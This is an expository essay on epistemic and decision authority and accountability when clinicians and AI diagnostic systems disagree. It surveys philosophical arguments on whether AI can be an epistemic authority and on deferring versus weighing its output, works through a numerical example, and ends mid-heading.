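# Authority and accountability when people and AI systems disagree

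## What it means to know best, to decide and to answer for a decision

Hospitals, courts, banks and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to diagnose disease, estimate risks and sort applications, and some of these systems now also carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Eventually, a system's output will conflict with a person's judgment. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors and computer scientists have asked what should happen then, and who must answer for a bad outcome.

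A physician reads a patient's CT scan, a set of cross-sectional images that a computer assembles from X-rays, as normal, but an AI system flags an abnormality in the same images. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with this situation. The paper uses "disagreement" to mean only that the system's output diverges from the course the clinician prefers, and does not assume that the system is an agent with opinions of its own.

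The patient has at least three questions. Whose reading of the scan is more likely to be right? Who decides whether the patient gets another scan, a biopsy or a discharge letter? And who owes an explanation if the patient goes home with a tumour, or has a biopsy because of a harmless shadow? These questions are easy to confuse. Someone who says that the computer is better at reading scans, so the doctor should do what it recommends, is assuming that the answer to the first question also settles the second.

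A source has *epistemic authority* on a subject when its superior position gives others a strong reason to believe its judgments. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) requires the source to have a substantial advantage that the other party correctly recognises, while Arnon Keren holds that an authority's word is also a reason to disregard one's other evidence. *Decision authority* is the right to decide what is done, whether or not the holder knows best. *Answerability* is the duty to give reasons for a decision, and for its errors, to the people it affects.

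*Accountability* is answerability plus exposure to blame, sanction or the duty to repair the damage. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A physician who read a scan carefully but missed the tumour may owe the patient an honest account of that reading without deserving blame. Whether anyone must compensate the patient is a separate legal question.

### "An authority" and "in authority"

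In a 1973 essay, *On the Concept of Authority in Political Philosophy*, Richard B. Friedman separated knowing from deciding by distinguishing being "an authority" from being "in authority". A celebrated bridge player is an authority on bridge, and other players have good reason to believe what she tells them about a hand. A police officer directing traffic is in authority, and drivers stop at the raised hand without first checking that the officer understands traffic better than they do. Joseph Raz, whose work shaped much of the later debate, discussed a similar distinction in 1979 between being an authority and having authority, as Croce notes in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*.

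In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the bridge player is a theoretical authority and the officer a practical one. A theoretical authority's judgment, such as a doctor's diagnosis, is a reason to believe something, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to act. Most theorists add that this reason to act is "content-independent", meaning that it depends on who issued the directive and in what form, not on the merits of what it requires. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, a road engineer who is sure that 65 would be safe still has a duty to drive no faster than 55.

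Friedman thought that the two kinds of authority rest on opposite assumptions. People listen to an expert because they expect that they would reach the same answer if they knew what the expert knows. They set up an office because they expect to go on disagreeing and need somebody to end the matter. It follows that an expert's standing depends on performance in a way that an official's does not. If the bridge player's advice starts losing games, her friends can simply stop taking it. A referee who makes a bad call is still the referee. (The contrast is a little less clean in practice, since people would hardly go on accepting an office unless they shared some belief about what it was good for.)

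Epistemic authority is also limited to a narrow domain. Jäger gives the example of a virologist, whom a layperson should listen to about a pandemic but not, as a rule, about plumbing. The expert's authority can also lapse if the expert loses the relevant skills or the layperson acquires them.

Societies often join the two kinds of authority on purpose. A city puts its fire chief in command because she knows about fires and rescues, so her practical authority rests on her superior knowledge. But the person appointed will not always know best. A newly hired firefighter who used to design warehouses may know better than the chief how long a particular warehouse roof will hold, and the chief still decides whether the crew goes in.

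In government, the person who knows most about a subject is routinely not the one who decides and answers for the decision. Suppose a finance minister's chief economist warns that a tax cut will cost more than the minister expects. The minister may accept that the economist knows more about the subject but cuts the tax anyway, for reasons that may be good or bad. When the shortfall appears, parliament questions the minister. The economist was an authority on the subject, but the minister had to explain the decision because the minister was in authority and made it.

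The philosopher David Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, argues that a binding command moves responsibility from the person who obeys to the person who gave the order. His example is an officer who orders a soldier to confiscate a car. If the army turns out not to need the car, the owner should complain to the officer, because the soldier took it on the officer's authority. The soldier must still answer for checking that the order came from the right person and was within that person's remit, for refusing to commit an atrocity, and for how the confiscation went. If the officer left the choice of car to the soldier, the soldier also answers for a bad choice.

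On this account, advice and requests, unlike commands, leave the person who acts answerable for the decision. A doctor can give a patient a compelling reason to go to hospital, and the patient may even have an obligation to go, but the patient still has to answer for the decision. If someone helps a friend move house and the helper's family feels neglected, the family may blame both of them, and the helper cannot pass the complaint on to the friend. An AI system's recommendation to a physician looks like advice in this sense. A critic can object to Owens's claim about commands that blame depends on what a person knew and wanted, which nobody else's declaration can change. Owens replies that commands already change what people have a duty to do, so it should not be very surprising if they also change who must answer for doing it.

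Someone can also be right about the facts and still decide badly, because a decision requires weighing the possible outcomes as well as estimating how likely they are. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or from a less urgent stomach or bowel complaint. The physician suspects the less urgent complaint and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the system reports a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. They disagree partly about a fact, the probability of a heart problem. But even if both put it at 15%, one might favour admission and the other a follow-up appointment, since the choice also depends on how bad a missed heart attack would be, how much the patient dreads a hospital stay and who else needs the bed. Knowing the probability better does not by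 itself entitle anyone to weigh those things on the patient's behalf.

### Who is involved, and how much the system does

The CT case involves four parties besides the system. The company that built and trained the software is the *developer*, the hospital that put it into service is the *deployer*, the physician who works with its output is the *user*, and the patient who is subject to the result is the *affected person*. One party can hold more than one of these positions. Somebody who asks a chatbot about her own chest pain is both user and affected person, and a bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer.

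The distinction matters because one party can control a decision while another is blamed for it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) warns that the providers of AI systems may keep more influence over them than they publicly acknowledge, while the people operating the systems carry a disproportionate share of the responsibility for failures. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on organisations, says that different people may commission a system, maintain the evidence behind it, approve its use and act on its output. It proposes that each should answer in proportion to their influence and control.

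How much a person controls depends in turn on the arrangement. Three are worth separating, and the CT scan can illustrate all of them.

- **The system advises.** A mark appears on the image, and nothing further happens until the physician decides what to do about it.
- **The output takes effect unless a person objects.** The flag books a second scan automatically, and the booking stands unless the physician cancels it by the end of the day.
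- **The system acts.** An *AI agent*, meaning a system that takes actions such as sending messages or changing files, orders the scan, writes to the patient and moves another appointment to make room. The person or organisation on whose behalf it does this is its *principal*.

The physician formally has the last word in the first two arrangements. If the physician is busy or distracted, however, the system's output has no effect in the first but is put into practice in the second. In the third, there may be no chance for anyone to object before the action, so any human control must come from limits set beforehand or correction afterwards.

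Real products do not always fit a single category. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots), gives the example of a bank. In one design, a case handler can pay money out directly. In another, the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it. Either role may be filled by a person or a language model. The coding agent Codex has three settings, "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". How much authority it has depends on the setting, and the study measures authority separately for each configuration.

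It also helps to consider authority separately for each action. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, an actor may have permission to propose something but not to execute it, or to stop a process but not to redirect it. Teams can delegate routine and reversible steps to the AI system fairly freely, while costly or irreversible ones may need stronger authorisation.

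The person with the formal power to decide may still not be the one who is really deciding. According to the same framework, whoever controls which evidence and options reach the decision-maker can shape the outcome without any right of approval. Software that sorts scans and puts those it scores as low-risk at the bottom of a long list influences which patients get a prompt reading, although its official role is only to advise. Users' beliefs about a system's competence can also give it an informal authority that nobody assigned to it.

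A person's approval is meaningful only if they can inspect the relevant evidence, ask for further checks and refuse. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* lists several ways approval can fall short: a recommendation takes effect by default, the approver lacks the capacity to question it, or the record shows who signed but not why. In the last case, the patient could learn the physician's name but not the reasons for the decision.

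### Reliability, calibration and opacity

*Reliability* is how often a source is right on cases of a given kind. A single percentage rarely captures it. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans and 20 of them have an abnormality. A system flags 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 healthy patients, so it classifies 949 scans correctly, or 94.9%. A physician who called every scan normal without looking would be right 98% of the time but would miss all 20 abnormalities.

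Only 18 of the system's 67 flags (about 27%) are correct, so a flag on its own is more likely to be wrong than right. The physician should probably still look again, because a flag raises the patient's chance of an abnormality from 2% to about 27%.

A system can be more reliable than a person and still be unreliable. If it solves 40% of a set of very hard diagnostic puzzles and a physician solves 20%, it solves twice as many but is still wrong most of the time. Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert, which Croce discusses, therefore requires experts to meet some absolute standard as well as outperform most people. A small advantage may not matter much either. Jäger remarks that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally treat the first as an authority for the second.

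People usually estimate reliability from a *track record*, the past cases in which someone later found out the truth. A track record is useful only to the extent that those cases resemble the current one. A system that did well at a large teaching hospital may do worse with an older scanner or younger patients. A software update can also leave a hospital relying on an earlier version's results.

*Calibration* concerns confidence. A source is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Take all the days on which a forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain: if she is well calibrated, it rained on about 70% of them. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

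P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

Calibration and reliability don't always go together. A system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not very reliable. One that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99.9% confidence is reliable but overconfident, and its scores don't help users tell its errors from its correct answers. For a physician facing a flag, calibration makes a confidence score informative about this scan as well as about scans in general. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability only if someone has checked such scores against outcomes, preferably for patients like this one, since overconfidence about one group and underconfidence about another can cancel out in the average.

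A system is *opaque* when users cannot find out why it gave its output. Many current systems compute their results from millions or billions of numerical settings learned in training, and no single setting corresponds to anything a radiologist would recognise as a reason. Commercial secrecy can make a system even more opaque. An opaque system may still be highly reliable, and people can establish this by testing it from outside. Pozzi and colleagues discuss such external indicators of reliability, as well as software that generates an explanation after the fact. They note evidence that these explanations can give users a false sense of justification.

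Outside tests help the physician answer the patient's first question more than the third. With a good record of the system's past results, the physician can tell the patient how often flags of this kind have been correct, but may not be able to explain what in this scan triggered the flag.

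## Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

A hospital can test a diagnostic system and find that it reads scans better than many of the doctors who use it. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the system an epistemic authority, as a good radiologist is, or only a very good device. The question is difficult partly because most definitions of epistemic authority describe people. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does, and passes some of it on by telling the novice things. Knowing something involves believing it, and on most accounts telling somebody something involves intending to communicate. Current AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor intentions, although some philosophers think otherwise.

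### Authority without beliefs

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority even if it has no beliefs. As Mizrahi explains in a critical reply, *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald considers three options: deny that large language models (LLMs) are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. He chooses the third because a user's relation to such a system resembles a novice's relation to an expert in so many other ways.

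His view is functional, in that it concerns what a source does for the people who rely on it. A system can be an authority if it is much better placed than its user to get the answer right and can help the user do so. Deferring to the system means treating its output as an indicator of the truth, strong enough for the user to believe what the output suggests. The output must also be reliably connected to the truth. A doctor can therefore defer to a flag on a scan without supposing that the software believes anything.

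Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists some of the ways AI systems resemble human experts. Some systems already give the kind of help that people seek from experts, and in some narrow tasks they make fewer errors than experts do. They detect patterns that their users would never find. Their reasoning is often opaque, but so is an expert's to most laypeople. Lange also responds to the objection about beliefs, arguing that any definition of authority that requires beliefs must be wrong because it is so plausible that some systems already serve as authorities. This argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already find that plausible.

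A more general defence comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On that theory, a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output even if the system understands nothing, as long as its outputs are reliably correct. Most people already rely on their eyesight in roughly this way, without knowing how it works.

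### A diagnostic system against Jäger's definition

Jäger's definition, which Lange quotes in full, makes recognised authority relative to a person, a domain, a time and an epistemic goal. A source has this authority if the person correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach the goal, and if it has this ability because its epistemic position is substantially better than hers.

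Suppose again that a system catches 18 of 20 abnormalities and wrongly flags 49 of 980 healthy patients. A junior doctor would catch 12 and wrongly flag 80, so the system has a substantial advantage over her. A chest specialist would catch 19 and wrongly flag 15, so it has no advantage over him. The system can therefore be an authority for the junior doctor but not for the specialist, even on the same scan. Similarly, a family doctor is an authority about heart conditions for most patients but not for a cardiologist.

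Whether the system is an authority for the junior doctor also depends on her goal. It is an authority if she wants a true belief about whether the scan shows an abnormality, because the flag helps with that. But if she wants to understand what makes the shadow suspicious, a system that only produces flags can't help her, however accurate it is, and so isn't an authority for that purpose.

The hardest condition for a machine to meet is being "prepared" to help. Lange takes this to mean willing, and software isn't willing to do anything. But the condition's purpose doesn't depend on having a will. A brilliant doctor who refuses to talk, or who exaggerates risks to sell treatments, is no use to a patient. Software can fail in a similar way, for instance if a vendor sets it to flag too many scans because the vendor also sells follow-up tests. One could therefore read "prepared" as describing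 what the system does when a doctor submits a scan, and what its makers set it up to do. A diagnostic system that isn't set up to mislead meets the condition on that reading, though probably no present system does if the word requires a state of mind.

Recognition is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. The junior doctor must correctly believe that the system can help her, but under the definition as Lange quotes it, she does not need good evidence for that belief. A patient who trusts an excellent system because its screen looks professional would also qualify. Milella and Cabitza (2026) use the word "algority" for people's tendency to confer epistemic authority on algorithms where they might otherwise defer to human experts, and have built a survey to measure it. A high score would show that someone treats algorithms as authorities, but not whether the algorithms deserve it.

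Keren's definition also requires that an authority's word give the listener a reason to disregard her other evidence. Suppose the junior doctor knows the patient had lung surgery last month, and the system has only the images. The system may still be far better than she is on average, which is enough for Jäger, but she seems to have no reason to disregard the surgery. A follower of Keren could reply that the system is not an authority on recently operated lungs. Even then, she can't disregard everything else she knows. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing it on its authority, and she would face this tension whenever she asked whether the system's record covered her patient.

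The functional view may count too many things as authorities. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, points out that a tree's rings reliably indicate its age. If anything that supplies a strong enough indicator of the truth is an authority, the rings are an authority on the tree's age, which Bell finds clearly unacceptable. However, in the passage that Mizrahi quotes, Hauswald is defining deference, not authority. He can add that an authority must also be better placed than the user across a range of questions and must respond to the ones she asks, as a diagnostic system does for each new patient. These conditions exclude the tree's rings, but they make authority a matter of degree, and a good pocket calculator comes uncomfortably close to meeting them.

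### Prediction and understanding

*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that accurate prediction is not enough for expertise. The paper starts from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities. It argues that an expert needs a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they don't show.

A hypothetical case shows why someone might want this requirement. A hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, and a system meant to detect lung disease learns to flag the faint image noise that scanner produces. The system is accurate as long as the hospital keeps doing this, but it has learned nothing about lungs. Once the hospital replaces the scanner, the system will get cases wrong that a radiologist who understands lung disease would still get right.

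Defenders of Hauswald's view can accept all of this and reply that the system was never reliable over the cases that mattered, since proper testing would have included other scanners. On this view, understanding is valuable because it makes accuracy last, and a system that stayed accurate across enough new hospitals and patients would give users what they need from an authority. This seems right when the user wants a true belief, but accuracy alone doesn't help a patient who wants an explanation.

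The argument also concerns expertise, which Lange distinguishes from authority because only expertise requires an absolute standard. According to a summary in *New Publication*, from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, Ferrario and his co-authors allow that AI systems can have a "weak authority" in certain contexts.

Ferrario and his co-authors do accept one kind of expert that includes a machine. They argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. For the patient with the scan, the authority would be the radiologist working with the software. This account suits the ordinary work of a good department, but it is less helpful when the radiologist and the software disagree, because the radiologist then has to judge how much the software's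 output is worth on its own.

### Must an authority be accountable?

One of Mizrahi's two arguments against treating LLMs as authorities is that they are "bullshit machines". "Bullshit" is a technical term in this debate, and Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, applies it to a model that answers factual questions without first assessing whether its answers are true. She argues that language models can do this but need not, given suitable guardrails. Hauswald's reply to Mizrahi, published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, because a source that is indifferent to the truth could still be right nearly every time if the people who built it cared about the truth.

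The other argument is about accountability. Mizrahi argues that if LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs and nobody can hold them accountable, they should not have the status of epistemic authorities. The full argument, including the general premise it needs, is as follows.

1. Nothing is an epistemic authority unless it can take responsibility for its outputs and others can hold it accountable for them.
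2. LLMs cannot take responsibility for their outputs, and nobody can hold LLMs accountable for them.
3. Therefore, LLMs are not epistemic authorities.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is hard to deny for present AI systems. A court can fine the company and the company can withdraw the model, but the model bears no penalty and owes no one an apology. So whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 1.

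There is some case for reserving epistemic authority for those who can answer for their claims. A doctor who tells a patient that his scan is clear may be reliable, but she also vouches for the claim, and he can come back and demand her reasons. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related argument, that language models are not epistemic agents even when they are accurate, because they have no place where they test, withdraw or defend claims. (A system that runs its own code and corrects its answer does at least something similar.) Scientists constantly depend on results that they can't check. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) starts from the widely accepted view that this dependence requires trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who are accountable for their actions. She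 argues that opaque AI tools are therefore not suitable objects of trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that trust in AI-based science does not need full transparency.

Three cases test the premise.

A sailor finds an old tide table in a harbour office, with no author or publisher named. She checks it against the water every day for a year, and it is never off by more than a few minutes. She then has a strong reason to believe its prediction for tomorrow, although there is nobody she could complain to if it were wrong. A defender of premise 1 can reply that somebody once compiled the table and was accountable for it. That is probably true, but her confidence rests on the year of checking, and she would keep it even if she learned that the compiler was untrustworthy.

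A nurse is justified in believing a clinical thermometer's reading, although nobody can hold a thermometer accountable either, so justified belief does not require accountability. Authority might still require it, because most people would not call a thermometer an authority. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people trust clocks, maps and measuring instruments for their design and calibration, without treating them as epistemic authorities. Mizrahi could agree and put LLMs in the same class.

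The hardest case for premise 1 is an expert whom no one can sanction. A retired blood specialist with a few weeks to live looks at a friend's test results and writes down what she thinks is wrong. She has no licence to lose and will be dead before any court could hear a claim, but her opinion is as good as it was when she was practising. Her being able to give her reasons doesn't seem to be what matters either. If she died that night, her friend could no longer ask her anything, but the note would still be excellent evidence from someone who knew far more than he does. A defender of Mizrahi might say that she was the kind of being who could take responsibility when she wrote it. But then the premise no longer refers to any check that anyone can make, and it is hard to see why it should bear on whether the note is right.

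The cases separate reliability from two other properties that a good doctor usually also has. A source is entitled to trust, in Koskinen's demanding sense, if others can properly count on it to honour a commitment to them and can feel let down if it doesn't. A source is open to blame if others can fairly hold an error against it. The thermometer is only reliable. A careless colleague is open to blame without being reliable, and a careful one who makes an honest mistake may remain entitled to trust and deserve no blame. An AI system can be reliable without being entitled to trust or open to blame, and of the three properties, reliability is the one that bears directly on whether to believe it.

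The defenders' best reply is that accountability matters to belief because it is evidence of reliability. A laboratory that is held accountable for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them. If two laboratories have each been right in 97% of 5,000 tests, and only one accepts complaints, a patient has little reason today to believe one result more than the other. She may have more reason next year, since the accountable laboratory is more likely to notice and fix a fault. This concession matters a good deal for software that changes with every update, but it doesn't rescue premise 1.

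Sparrow and colleagues (2025) defend a weaker and more plausible version of the premise in *The Testimony Gap*. They argue that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A diagnostic system's output could then justify belief or action if the hospital accepted responsibility for it. The proposal is attractive as a rule for hospitals, because a patient who acts on a wrong reading needs someone to answer for it. But the example of the sailor's tide table counts against it as a claim about belief.

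### Instrument or expert

Philosophers of science also dispute whether to compare AI with experts. Boisseau (2026) argues against this popular analogy. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They consider Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and add that AI is a new kind of case in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

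Whether an AI system is called an instrument or an expert matters mostly because people check the two in different ways. A technician calibrates a thermometer against a known temperature and, because she knows how it works, can predict when it will give a false reading. A patient choosing a surgeon considers her training, her results and what other surgeons think of her, and can ask her questions. A diagnostic system partly fits both descriptions, so Majszak and Sartori seem to be right that the two categories overlap here. A hospital can run it on thousands of old scans with known outcomes, a test too long to give a radiologist, but nobody can tell from its design which patients it will misdiagnose.

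*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* proposes that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when there is sufficient understanding of what it can and cannot do. Software for a single kind of scan can meet this condition. It is harder for a general chatbot to meet, because people ask it about everything from tax to chest pain and its accuracy varies with the question. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2024) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

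### Changing the concepts or borrowing them

Bell doubts that the argument over definitions is worth having. He groups Hauswald with Ori Freiman, who coined "AI-testimony" for statements that reach people through an algorithm with no human directly involved, and calls their approach the Revisionary Stance. His main complaint is that new definitions don't answer the practical questions. If someone has to choose between two AI systems that give different answers in a field she knows nothing about, calling both of them epistemic authorities doesn't tell her which to believe. Nor does it guarantee that advice about choosing between human experts will apply to AI systems.

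New definitions of AI-testimony can also exclude cases they should cover. In Bell's example, a student has several LLMs each write an essay on the Soviet collapse, then picks one and hands it in. The professor spots the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like AI-testimony, yet it may fall outside Freiman's definition because a human chose the text.

Bell proposes to keep the old concepts and treat an AI system as if it were a human witness when answering a particular question, which he calls "modeling as a testifier". Adapting the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies, he applies a conclusion about the human witness to the AI system only if three conditions hold. The two must share observable features, those features must produce or ground the conclusion in the human case, and there must be no known difference that would break the connection.

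This works fairly well for a person choosing between two systems. People choosing between human experts look at track records, signs of bias and whether other experts agree. AI systems have track records in the same sense, and Bell treats inappropriate exclusions from a system's training data as the counterpart of an expert's bias. Agreement between systems is harder to interpret. If five doctors who trained in different places reach the same diagnosis, that is good evidence for it, but five models that learned from much the same data may share a mistake. Applying Bell's third condition would reveal this problem only if the person choosing knew about the shared data.

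Bell also shows how a first attempt to translate a condition from human experts to AI can go wrong. On one account, a layperson may defer to an expert whose reasoning is opaque to her only if she hasn't done the reasoning herself. Translated literally, the condition for AI would be that no person and no transparent system has done the task, which would allow someone to defer even when checking the answer would take a minute. Amber Ross, whose 2024 argument about opaque AI is Bell's main example, instead requires that neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale at which the opaque system will. The way to correct the translation is to return to the human case, find the feature that the first version missed, and add it.

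Bell accepts that his method is weaker when a question depends on a system's internal workings, such as how a particular kind of training affects its answers. The method can't settle Mizrahi's objection either. Bell says that AI systems lack some human features, including vulnerability to the consequences of one's judgments and the capacity to be a fitting target of resentment, but he thinks that these don't affect an expert's function of supplying knowledge. Someone who accepts premise 1 will say that they do, and that the third condition therefore fails before the comparison can start. Cases like the dying specialist's note are needed to decide between these two views, and they favour Bell.

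## Deferring to the system or weighing its output as evidence

Suppose a hospital accepts that its diagnostic system is an epistemic authority for its junior doctors. One of them reads a scan as normal, and then the system flags it. She could set her own reading aside and accept the system's, or she could weigh the flag as evidence against her own reading. Philosophers developed both approaches for human experts before anyone applied them to AI.

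### The preemption thesis

The case for setting her reading aside goes back to Joseph Raz's account of practical authority. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator each have reasons for thinking that their side should win. Raz argued that the arbitrator's ruling replaces those reasons rather than adding to them, because there would be little point in having an arbitrator if both parties kept acting on their own view of the case. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Her *preemption thesis*, as Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) presents it, is that someone who realises that an authority believes something should believe it too, and should replace all her earlier reasons on the question with the single reason that the authority believes it.

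Replacing a reason is different from outweighing it. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. The colleague has given him no evidence that the widgets are another colour, but their appearance no longer counts as evidence for or against their being red. Looking harder or asking friends to look won't help. Information that removes or weakens the reason to trust a source on a given question is a *defeater*. The colleague's information is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Grundmann thinks an expert's word undercuts a layperson's own reasons in the same way.

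The best-known argument for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which Lange traces to Raz and Zagzebski. Applied to the doctor and the diagnostic system, it goes roughly as follows.

1. On questions of this kind, the system has been right more often than the doctor.
2. If she adopts its answer every time, she can expect to be right as often as it is.
3. If she weighs its answer against her own reasons, she will sometimes end up with a different answer. (If she never does, the weighing makes no difference to her answers.)
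4. Whenever that happens, she is relying on the judgment with the worse record.
5. So she can expect to be right less often if she weighs than if she always adopts the system's answer.

The last step doesn't quite follow. The doctor's record is worse over all cases, but it might be better in the cases where she would depart from the system, depending on how well she picks them.

Lange calls the application to AI "AI Preemptionism" and formulates it in order to reject it. He grants that it has a special appeal, since narrow systems don't get tired, can improve faster than a person can, and operate without the social and economic pressures on human experts. (The last point is doubtful, because the companies that build the systems are under plenty of economic pressure.)

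### Two arguments for deference in medicine

Medical ethicists have reached similar conclusions more directly. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that a practitioner who knows of a more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable source has an epistemic obligation to align her verdicts with it. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MR image should adopt the view of a specialist in reading such images. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in every respect in which the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, the specialist should defer to the system for the same reason. Deference is easy for the general practitioner in this example because she is unsure, but it is harder to say what a doctor should do when she already has a firm view.

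Bjerring and Busch assume that future systems will outperform human experts, and the evidence they cite is suggestive at best. In one study, software that distinguished radiation damage from recurring brain tumours was right in 12 of 15 cases, while two expert neuroradiologists were right in 7 and 8, but 15 cases are too few to establish much. In another study, of referrals for eye disease, the system's error rate was 5.5% and the two best retina specialists' were 6.7% and 6.8%. That gap narrowed considerably when clinicians could use the patient's history and clinical notes, as they normally would.

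They also qualify the obligation. It holds only if everything else is equal, and it might not hold if medical judgment includes practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, or if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Following an opaque system also leaves the practitioner with less understanding of why a diagnosis is right, which makes it harder for her and the patient to reach a decision based on shared information. They mainly conclude that the epistemic obligation conflicts with this ideal of patient-centred medicine, and they leave open which should take priority.

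The second argument concerns a doctor and a system that seem evenly matched. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. As Pozzi and colleagues report, Grote and Berens think that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", since it has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. But they also think it is hard to say how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing more about how it reaches its outputs. They argue more broadly that such algorithms bring trade-offs and don't straightforwardly improve clinical decisions.

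Their reason for deferring is sensible as far as it goes. Several experts' opinions are usually better evidence than one expert's, and an algorithm trained on them may preserve some of that advantage. It may also preserve mistakes those experts shared, including mistakes the dermatologist learned from the same textbooks. If both confidence figures were well calibrated and the two sources erred independently, neither answer would be more likely than the other. So the case for deferring has to be that the dermatologist's figure is less trustworthy than the algorithm's, which could be checked. Grundmann's *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* defends a version of preemption even for disagreements between equals.

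### When should a less reliable person overrule a more reliable system?

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can't perform better than physicians without sometimes disagreeing with them. An example shows how often the two could disagree and what a doctor should do when that happens.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows an abnormality. Yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks. The system is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, whether the true answer is yes or no. Their errors are independent, meaning that one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is.

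- Both are right in 720 cases (0.9 × 0.8).
- Only the system is right in 180 (0.9 × 0.2).
- Only the doctor is right in 80 (0.1 × 0.8).
- Both are wrong in 20 (0.1 × 0.2).

The doctor and the system disagree in 260 cases, or 26%. The system is right in 180 of those, or about 69%. So it is wrong in nearly a third of disagreements, though in only a tenth of cases overall. The doctor's score depends on how she handles these 260 cases.

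| When they disagree, the doctor ... | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| always keeps her own answer | 800 |
| overrules the system in a random 30% of cases | 870 |
| always defers | 900 |
| overrules it in half the cases where she is right and a tenth of those where she is wrong | 922 |
| overrules it only when she is right | 980 |

If she overrules the system at random, she is right in the 720 cases where both are right, 70% of the 180 where only the system is, and 30% of the 80 where only she is. The total is 720 + 126 + 24 = 870, or 87.0%, which is worse than always deferring. The track-record argument describes a doctor like this, who is no more likely to overrule the system when she is right than when she is wrong. If she picks her cases well, she gets 720 + 162 + 40 = 922, or 92.2%, which is better than the system alone.

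She can improve on deferring without being right in most disagreements. But overruling would do harm in 180 cases and good in only 80, so to come out ahead, her rate of overruling must be more than 2.25 times as high (180 divided by 80) when she is right as when she is wrong. In the fourth row it is five times as high.

Of course, nobody knows at the time which cases those are. What the doctor does have is her confidence in this particular reading. Call it *c*, and suppose it is well calibrated, so that she is right in a fraction *c* of the cases in which she feels this sure. If the system's accuracy is still 90% in those cases, then

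P(doctor right and system wrong) = *c* × 0.1

P(doctor wrong and system right) = (1 − *c*) × 0.9

She should overrule the system only if the first probability is larger than the second. This happens when 0.1*c* > 0.9 − 0.9*c*, which simplifies to *c* > 0.9, so her calibrated confidence on this case must exceed the system's 90% reliability.

A doctor who is right 80% of the time overall can still meet this condition fairly often. Suppose she is 95% sure of her answer in half her cases and 65% sure in the other half, and both figures match how often she is right. If she keeps her own answer in the first half and defers to the system in the second, she will be right in 92.5% of cases. But if she feels 95% sure and is right only 85% of the time, overruling the system in those cases will make her right in 85% of them, when deferring would have made her right in 90%.

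The rule also requires the clinician to use the confidence she had before she saw the output. In many hospitals she may not get the chance to form a judgment first, because, as *When the Algorithm Speaks First* notes, the algorithm delivers its result on every case before the clinician has asked for it. The rule concerns only which answer is more likely to be true, not whether to order a second scan.

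### What correlated errors change

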